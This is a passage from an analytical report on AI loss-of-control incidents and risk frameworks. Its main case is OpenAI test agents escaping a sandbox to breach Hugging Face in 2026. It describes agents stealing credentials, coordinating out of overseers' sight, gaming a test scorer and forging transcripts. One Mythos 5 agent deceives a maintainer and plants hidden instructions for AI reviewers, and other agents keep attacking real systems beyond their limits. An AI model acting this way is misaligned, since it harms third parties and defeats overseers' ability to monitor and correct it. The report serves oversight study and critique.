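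Dubber and Lazar expect replication to make such an agent much harder to contain than a military robot. An out-of-control robot soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, whereas software can copy itself and needs neither. This contrast is too sharp, because the 2026 experiments suggest that the need for GPUs would limit a spreading agent much as the need for fuel limits a robot. Dubber and Lazar suggest that an agent could split its model across many ordinary machines. They accept that slow connections would seriously reduce its performance, but consider this an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years.

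They also answer three objections, one of which is that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision. They reply that WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world and caused more than $14 billion in damage without any ability to adapt. This answer is weaker than it seems, because those worms followed simple, fixed instructions, which are less likely to go wrong than a long series of decisions by a language model. The Toronto experiment supports their view better, since its worm spread even though most of its attempts failed.

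A second objection is that defenders would notice such large files moving between machines. Dubber and Lazar point to several thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that nobody detected in time. They add that an agent could install its full model on only a few powerful machines and leave small programs elsewhere. Guan and colleagues later tested a similar design. Some copies could therefore plausibly escape notice, but a growing population of them would give defenders many chances to find one.

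The last objection is that states could agree to ban these weapons. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, because inspectors can't easily verify what software a state has, and stolen code spreads in a way that nuclear material does not. They cite the US National Security Agency hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers published. A ban might still discourage some states from building a dead hand, even if it could not stop secret research.

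The argument gives less indication of how likely all this is. A state usually wants to decide when and where to use its weapons, and a self-spreading agent could damage its own or its allies' networks, so military planners have a strong reason to limit replication. But such caution can fail. The NotPetya malware, which the US and British governments attribute to the Russian military, spread far beyond its original target. Dubber and Lazar recommend that infrastructure operators keep manual controls and divide their networks into separate parts. Both measures would also help against human hackers, as manual control did in Ukraine in 2015.

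## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and the systems they broke into were real. In the replication experiments, by contrast, researchers had told the agents to spread, and had set aside machines for the purpose.

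OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the intrusion on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a second detailed account published the same day, reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages they had exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

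### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test made up of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit one specified vulnerability in a target program and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, any other method counted as a failure. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure everything the models could do.

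Many of the tasks probably had no valid solution. ExploitGym estimates that the specified vulnerability can't be used to solve the task in 30–40% of the targets, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks (22%). These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

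About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents at once, and many had large enough budgets to run for days.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The agents got out by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied their software packages and had internet access. Agents could also see traces of each other's activity in this service. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the service to post a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. These were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, at most 6% if it had launched 20,000 or more.

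The agents soon began to organise their work. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then assigned work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents also introduced rules for pausing or vetoing each other's plans, and later used cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. The system often worked badly. For example, one agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

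In GovAI's threat model of an attack on the power grid, coordination is the attacker's main constraint. In the Hugging Face intrusion, hundreds of agents divided up a complex operation without a human manager. But they attacked one company, which is much easier than attacking dozens of separate sites at once.

On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent took confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% joined quickly.

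In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site and copied four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published while the company was still investigating, described the affected data as a limited set of internal datasets. OpenAI later found that the agents had also downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

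Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted by users on the site). The agents proposed a change to private source code, but it never reached the live product. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The agents also misused an account and a rented server belonging to customers of two other companies, but OpenAI found no wider damage to either company's systems. The harm was therefore limited to a serious breach of confidentiality and the cleanup, and no essential service failed.

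Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, after about two days, but the agents had gained administrator access in less than one. Most of the agents had stopped running before the lockout, and nobody has explained why. The intrusion is a rare example of capable agents facing a real security team, as AISI's ranges had no defenders.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe.

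On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems, where agents were gaining administrator access. Staff first treated this as a separate problem. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the likely connection the same day and announced it publicly on 21 July. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to connect the attack to its own test.

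There had been earlier warnings:

| Date | Warning sign | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Similar activity continued through June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool noticed agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the package service crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
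| 19 July | A monitoring tool noticed unusual activity by internal accounts | Staff began stopping the test within six hours |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely accepts this, and writes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The 5 July episode is the hardest to excuse, because staff had found an actual takeover and traced it to agents. But the managers in charge of incidents did not realise that the agents had been communicating with each other. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service less than two days after it came online.

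### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by searching for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal the answers. But they had inferred from the research paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions. They expected it to reject a correct flag if they had obtained it in the wrong way. Hugging Face might hold the scorer's code or records of earlier attempts, and either could show them how to get past this check.

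OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated, so they did not need the attack even to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and the two motives overlap because a record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and clues about scoring. Their explanation still fits the evidence better than OpenAI's, because it accounts for why agents that already had the flags kept going.

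Neither account suggests that the agents were trying to do damage. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. The agents did recognise that the attack was out of bounds. One noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised access only to the target server. Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, calling it social engineering. But such concerns rarely stopped the agents. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did so.

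### How rewards for passing tests lead to this

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes whatever behavior led to a high score more likely. If the grader checks only the result, it also rewards a model that reached it by cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Broken tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task that has no honest solution. In 950 of them it tries to solve the task as intended and fails. In the other 50 it looks for weaknesses in the surrounding system, and ten of these attempts succeed. Training rewards only those ten, so it encourages a method the model used in just 5% of its attempts.

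OpenAI found examples in its training records. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no such setting, so the agent took administrator control of its own environment and changed the time. OpenAI's system also rewarded the model in cases like this. Both cheating and this kind of probing became more common over training runs that contributed to the research model. That model had also trained during the weeks when agents could use the earlier message boards and reach the internet, so it may have learned those habits directly.

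The July runs were tests, and the agents were probably repeating what training had taught them. This explains their persistence and cheating well, but it is less clear why some agents sacrificed their own results for the others. Several deliberately risked crashing their runs, or ended them early, to learn something about the scorer that only other agents could use. OpenAI suspects that the agents learned to cooperate by training with an official collaboration tool, then extended that cooperation to unapproved channels. That is plausible, but neither report describes training a similar model without the tool to see whether the cooperation disappeared.

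### What the investigators could not determine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI agreed to seven questions and limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response, how the conduct arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's report covers some of these topics, but outsiders have not verified its account. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months, to examine the causes of such conduct and check whether a developer's planned fixes address them.

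OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the independent report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions, but they stand by their findings.

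There was far too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing. The investigators found no case of it lying to them but are not confident they would have noticed one. They also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

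Some of the records are unreliable too. Agents had learned to make their transcripts show false commands or results, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain such forgeries. The ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but the same technique could also mislead people investigating an incident. The investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler forgeries.

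The attack ended after a large share of the agents, including all 11 of the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know what it was. It is therefore unknown how much further the agents would have got without this interruption.

### Was it a loss of control?

The argument for using the term is that nobody ordered the attack and that it went unnoticed for days. The reports confirm that nobody ordered it, although OpenAI had instructed the agents to hack a test program, trained most of them to be unusually persistent and removed their usual safeguards. The instructions allowed them to attack only that program and ruled out other methods.

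The second point is true of OpenAI but not of Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion and ended it. OpenAI's staff had also seen agents misbehave in May, June and early July, but did not recognize where this conduct was leading.

Sceptics can answer that the agents did not try to survive or spread, and that ordinary security would have stopped them. Neither report describes an agent copying its model's weights or setting itself up on another machine. Many agents accepted the end of their runs, and when Hugging Face revoked their access, some just waited or reported the problem to the board. These agents were quite different from the self-replicating ones in METR's threat model.

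Their access did spread, however, and some of it outlasted them. Agents created administrator accounts, left a program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new instructions every five seconds, and passed their notes to successors. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. A group of agents can therefore remain a problem after its members have stopped, even if none of them tries to preserve itself.

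The claim about ordinary security is only partly right. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during the test. But if 700 agents would otherwise have attacked, about seven might still do so, and one is enough to find a way in and tell the rest. The agents also used previously unknown vulnerabilities, so keeping software up to date would not have been enough to stop them. A sandbox with no direct or indirect route to the internet would probably have contained the agents, as would stopping the test on 27 June or 5 July. OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI developers, had taken neither of these ordinary precautions.

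The incident doesn't meet the narrow definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues use, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. It doesn't quite fit the broader definition either, because OpenAI could have stopped the test at any point. The company didn't know there was anything to stop, and it ended the test within hours once it took an alert seriously. "Temporary loss of oversight" describes this more accurately, although the distinction made no practical difference to Hugging Face, which had no way to switch the agents off.

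There is also disagreement about how much can be inferred about other agents from the incident. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents to coincide. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last. The outlier explanation is hard to accept in full because, although the July attack was exceptional in scale, OpenAI's timeline shows that the conduct that led to it had been going on for at least two months. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and on 26 May agents in unrelated work used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face.

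### What OpenAI stopped and changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and cut off most of the test environment's internet access. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything running on the research model's family and secured the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more version from the same family still running and shut it down. A developer that has decided to stop a model may therefore need several days to find every copy, even on its own computers.

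The legal consequences were less clear. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was uncertain whether the company would withdraw the complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent is an awkward test here because no person at OpenAI chose the target.

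Besides intruding into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents hijacked an outside wiki in 2026, according to Machine.

OpenAI now has automated monitors read its agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests, and it aims to extend this to every agent with access to tools. It says the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI wants staff to be notified within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Meeting both limits would leave the agents about an hour, compared with the 13 hours they took to spread through Hugging Face's servers. But faster alerts alone would not have prevented the attack, because staff received the 27 June alert and let the test continue. The more important change is that staff now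 need a reason to let a suspicious test continue, rather than a reason to stop it.

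## Other agents that acted on real systems in 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its tests had acted against outsiders. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that agents broke into outside organisations during their tests. Some of these agents crossed a limit they knew about. Others relied on instructions that described the test wrongly, which is mainly the fault of the people who ran it.

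### AISI's 122 runs with internet access

To compare a new cyber range with an older one, AISI tested seven models on them in 122 runs, each inside a virtual machine that kept the agent away from AISI's other systems. AISI had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not specifically told the agents to avoid other uses of the internet or to leave people alone. With earlier models, it had not been clear that safety-trained agents needed such instructions.

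In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the other five models' 44. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, inviting other agents to cooperate and explaining how to use accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts, so that agent's actions may account for part of the 21%.

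Most of the actions were part of one sustained attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving its code. When another GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, then replaced the code with a new harmful version and claimed to have corrected an accident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants that might review its proposal.

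The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that the margin had been narrow in several cases because avoiding harm had depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

The agents had been acting out of bounds since 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice until the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had been watching the test as it ran. Outsiders had probably recognised the malicious code before AISI did, since the agent argued with its critics before AISI stopped it.

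AISI had not anticipated that an agent would use its internet access against real people. It describes the incident as the first time it has seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But AI systems had acted deceptively without prompting before. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes an AI coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the loss and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. The Mythos 5 agent's conduct still seems new because it planned its deception in advance and aimed it at strangers.

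The difficulty of the task explains only part of this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. In others, the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. This counts against OpenAI's view that the Hugging Face intrusion was an outlier, at least insofar as that view relies on the tasks being impossible.

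### Breaches during developers' own tests

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It found six runs in which Claude had broken into real organisations, three in total, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each of the six, Claude had to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional network. Claude was told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied it.

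Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs it took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised in every run that the system was real, and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because its systems gave the year as 2026.
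- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models stopped, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. Six runs in three different tests are too few to show this.

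The damage spread most through Mythos 5's package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely checks new packages for malware, and which Claude had not known existed. Claude used login details stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic missed this fourth case in its first search because the AI agent it used overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the transcripts in August while collecting material for an independent review by METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

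| Test | What the agent knew about its limits | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Internet access allowed, with no specific ban on contacting or deceiving people | GitHub users, then AISI's security team | Up to three days |
| Anthropic, three breaches from April 2026 onwards | A simulation without internet access (untrue), with no limit on where to search | Anthropic, after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure | About three months for the earliest |
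| Anthropic, January 2026 | The test turned out to have internet access | Anthropic, while preparing for METR's review | About seven months |

Anthropic says the organisations affected by the first three breaches had not detected them. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress criticised the three-month delay and noted that Anthropic had started its review only two days after OpenAI's announcement. The delay also makes it harder to estimate how common such breaches are. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a search that missed one case may have missed others, and in most of the runs Claude probably never contacted a real system. All four cases came from one partner's tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, so the risk was concentrated in tests that were set up incorrectly.

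In a similar accident at Meta, a testing error gave a model internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Google has also disclosed breaches of outside organisations during tests. In 2026, an OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health services are critical infrastructure, but opening these files breached confidentiality rather than interrupting care.

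### Human error or an ignored limit

Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, told Scientific American that people had lumped together several different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. He said the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, also puts most of the blame on people. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said, adding that talk of an AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made an incident possible. The programmer Simon Willison similarly attributed the attack to the institute rather than the agent, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison (2026)).

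Mitchell's argument works best for Anthropic's tests. Claude had instructions to break into a system and was told, falsely, that it had no internet access. That statement didn't forbid Claude to go online. An agent that believes it cannot reach the outside world has little reason to worry about harming anyone there. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed offline if the instructions had clearly stated which systems it could attack.

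Anthropic therefore called the July cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend. This judgement is too generous to Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes that when a model kept going after recognising a real system, it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic's description attributes that reasoning to only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs. In the other two, the model knew the company was real and continued anyway.

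Mythos 5 is harder to judge. It considered whether it was in a simulation and wrongly concluded that it was. Stopping in a simulation would have meant failing a test, but continuing on the real internet exposed strangers to malicious code, so even a modest chance that the library was real was a good reason to stop. It also had plenty of hints that it was on the real internet. To register an account it needed an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, and it tried several ways of raising money to pay for a number before it found an email provider that did not require one. Anthropic accepts that this fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever Claude believed.

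AISI's case involved less human error of this kind, because AISI had not falsely described its test as offline. According to iTnews, the Mythos 5 agent judged GitHub more likely to be "genuinely real", but the agent seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise. AISI still bears some responsibility, because it gave the agent access without saying how to use it.

It is less clear whether GPT-5.6 Sol broke an explicit rule in the same test. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, OpenAI said the model's two actions used the internet in ways that the instructions prohibited. However, AISI lists the lack of a specific ban among the causes of the incident. Both could be right if the instructions set general limits on which systems the agent could use but did not mention the specific actions it took.

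The clearest case of an agent ignoring a limit happened inside OpenAI. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) recounts that one of the company's models was explicitly told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could submit a public proposal on GitHub. This did far less damage than Claude's malicious package, but it wasn't caused by an error in the instructions.

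Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, draws the more alarming conclusion. He notes that agents from several developers have used unauthorised methods when these seemed useful, even though the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it. The GitHub proposal and the false identities are stronger evidence for his view than the accidental connections. But he also says the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

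Developers can reduce human error by checking every connection before a test and stating accurately what is in scope. But better instructions do not help against an agent that ignores them, so it needs restrictions it cannot bypass. AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access and is building controls that can block out-of-scope actions during a test. These measures would help against both kinds of failure.

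### IST's warning indicators

Intelligence services often list the signs that would precede an attack, then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this method to loss of control. They call a worrying type of behaviour an indicator, and a documented example of it an indication.

They list seven indicators. Scheming means secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to obey. Manipulation means exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight, and deception means systematically creating false beliefs. Self-preservation means trying to avoid shutdown or correction. Unauthorised resource acquisition means obtaining access, permissions or help beyond the agent's limits. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns a goal that matches its developers' intention in training but leads to harm in a new situation. Drift is a gradual decline in good behaviour as a model is used and updated.

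The evidence then determines a warning level:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators together in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
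| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, and harm occurs on a large scale |

In August 2026, IST put the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2. It reasoned that they had moved from test environments to real systems and that all of them involved unauthorised resource acquisition. It found AISI's case the most concerning. (It gives Mythos 5's share there as 15 of 17 actions, whereas AISI counted 17 of 19.)

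### Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, grade events by their consequences. They reviewed 130 works on AI risks and found 40 scenarios that could count as loss of control, 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes limited harm that is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, for example through extinction.

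They do not regard Deviation as loss of control at all. Its upper boundary is about $1.4 billion in damage, which is a US government threshold of $1 billion from 2011, adjusted for inflation. In principle the scheme has two dimensions, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). In practice Stix and colleagues use the same economic estimate for both, on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

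Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62, and the smallest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71. The scale is logarithmic, so events with similar scores can differ greatly in damage. Because the scheme uses one estimate for both dimensions, it also can't distinguish a brief but expensive accident from a less expensive one that nobody can stop.

The $1 billion figure applied to cyberattacks on data. The same government assessment set the threshold at $100 million for cyberattacks that damage physical infrastructure. An agent that did $500 million of damage to a power station would have caused a national-level event by the government's standard, but only a Deviation by Apollo's. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries is exact.

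### Grading two of the cases

The two schemes give very different impressions of what Mythos 5 did when it tried to deceive the maintainer in AISI's test and when it uploaded a malicious package in Anthropic's test.

| | Pressure on the maintainer | The malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators that IST identified | Unauthorised resource acquisition, deception, manipulation | Unauthorised resource acquisition |
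| IST's warning level | 2 | 2 |
| Other levels its criteria could support | 1, 3 or 4 | 1, 3 or 4 |
| Degree on Apollo's scheme | Deviation | Deviation |

The maintainer case seems to belong higher than Level 2, and Level 3 fits the schema's wording best. IST found three indicators in the case, and two in the same system are enough for Level 3. Finding three in a single case is also one of the criteria for Level 4. Another is strategic concealment, which the agent's disguised changes to its code look like. But Level 4 also mentions widespread incidents and measurable harm, and it is unclear from the schema whether a case has to meet every criterion. A sceptic could argue for Level 1, since the agent was taking part in a controlled test.

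The package did measurable harm, so it could reach Level 4 if one criterion is enough. It is also debatable whether the package involved any unauthorised resource acquisition. IST says it clearly did, but Claude's instructions set no limits on where it could search, so "unauthorised" has to refer to limits that a reasonable person would have understood. The deception indicator is similarly hard to apply in the maintainer case. The agent created false beliefs in a real person but may have thought he was part of the exercise, and the definition does not specify whether the agent has to know that its victim is real.

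Apollo's scheme leaves much less room for disagreement here. Nobody has found any damage from the attempt on the maintainer. Even at $1 million per system, an invented and probably high figure, cleaning up after the package on the 15 systems would have cost about 1% of the threshold. Both incidents are Deviations, as is the 2025 database deletion, which Stix and colleagues use as an example. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpreted the same deletion as showing deception, scheming and self-preservation.

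IST grades warning signs and Apollo grades damage, so their schemes do not directly contradict each other. IST's report defines loss of control as a state in which operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what a system does, and neither case meets that definition. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition, which refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, it would cover both cases, since Anthropic and AISI did not reliably direct their agents. Stix and colleagues reject such a literal reading because it would also include a model that merely cheats on a test.

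IST's approach is more useful for deciding what to investigate, because a grade based on damage depends partly on luck. If the maintainer had approved the code, the agent would have behaved the same way up to that point, but the damage would have depended on how many people installed the software and what they used it for. Apollo's approach protects better against exaggeration, since a warning level can rise as incidents accumulate even if each one is small. Stix and colleagues recognise the limits of their cut-off, and write that some contained incidents may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse ones.

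## RAND's exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue agents

In the incidents of 2026, people could still cut agents off by stopping a test or replacing stolen passwords. RAND, a US research organisation, had already run an exercise on a crisis in which these measures would not be enough. It held the exercise, called "Robot Insurgency", four times over two months from spring 2025. Each time, different participants had to advise the president on a worldwide cyberattack.

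The participants played the principals of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who meet in a crisis to recommend a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour meetings that required no preparation. An expert briefed the group, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion.

In the scenario's first stage, an unknown attacker hijacks self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. In the second stage, a week later, the group learns that autonomous AI agents are responsible. The agents have spread through networks around the world and are taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

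RAND included robots in the scenario because it sees them as a way for software to do physical harm. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an attacker's control. But they also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

Fifty people took part in the four runs, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Analysts made up 11 of the 12 participants in the third run, but all 11 in the fourth were officials. Smith and colleagues don't separate the officials' views from the analysts', so the results may reflect how think tanks see such a crisis as much as how a government would handle it.

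### Different attackers, incompatible responses

In the first stage, participants disagreed about who was responsible, and the response they wanted depended on the attacker. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including steps to prevent Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue agent had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agent spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for that help, so acting on a mistaken attribution could rule out the response it needed.

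Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. This is worrying because officials are least certain in the first few days, when they also know least about who attacked them.

The groups did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which participants called "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. But isolating a data centre also cuts off any hospital or bank that relies on it, so officials might still regret that step.

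All four groups wanted to switch off vulnerable equipment, but they didn't know which equipment was vulnerable or whether the government could switch it off. They relied on the official list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too broad to show what to unplug first. The government would also need help from the companies that make and run the equipment, some of them abroad. Built-in off switches might make the equipment easier to shut down, but participants in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights.

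In the second stage, every group wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Participants in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks the government would need to organise its response.

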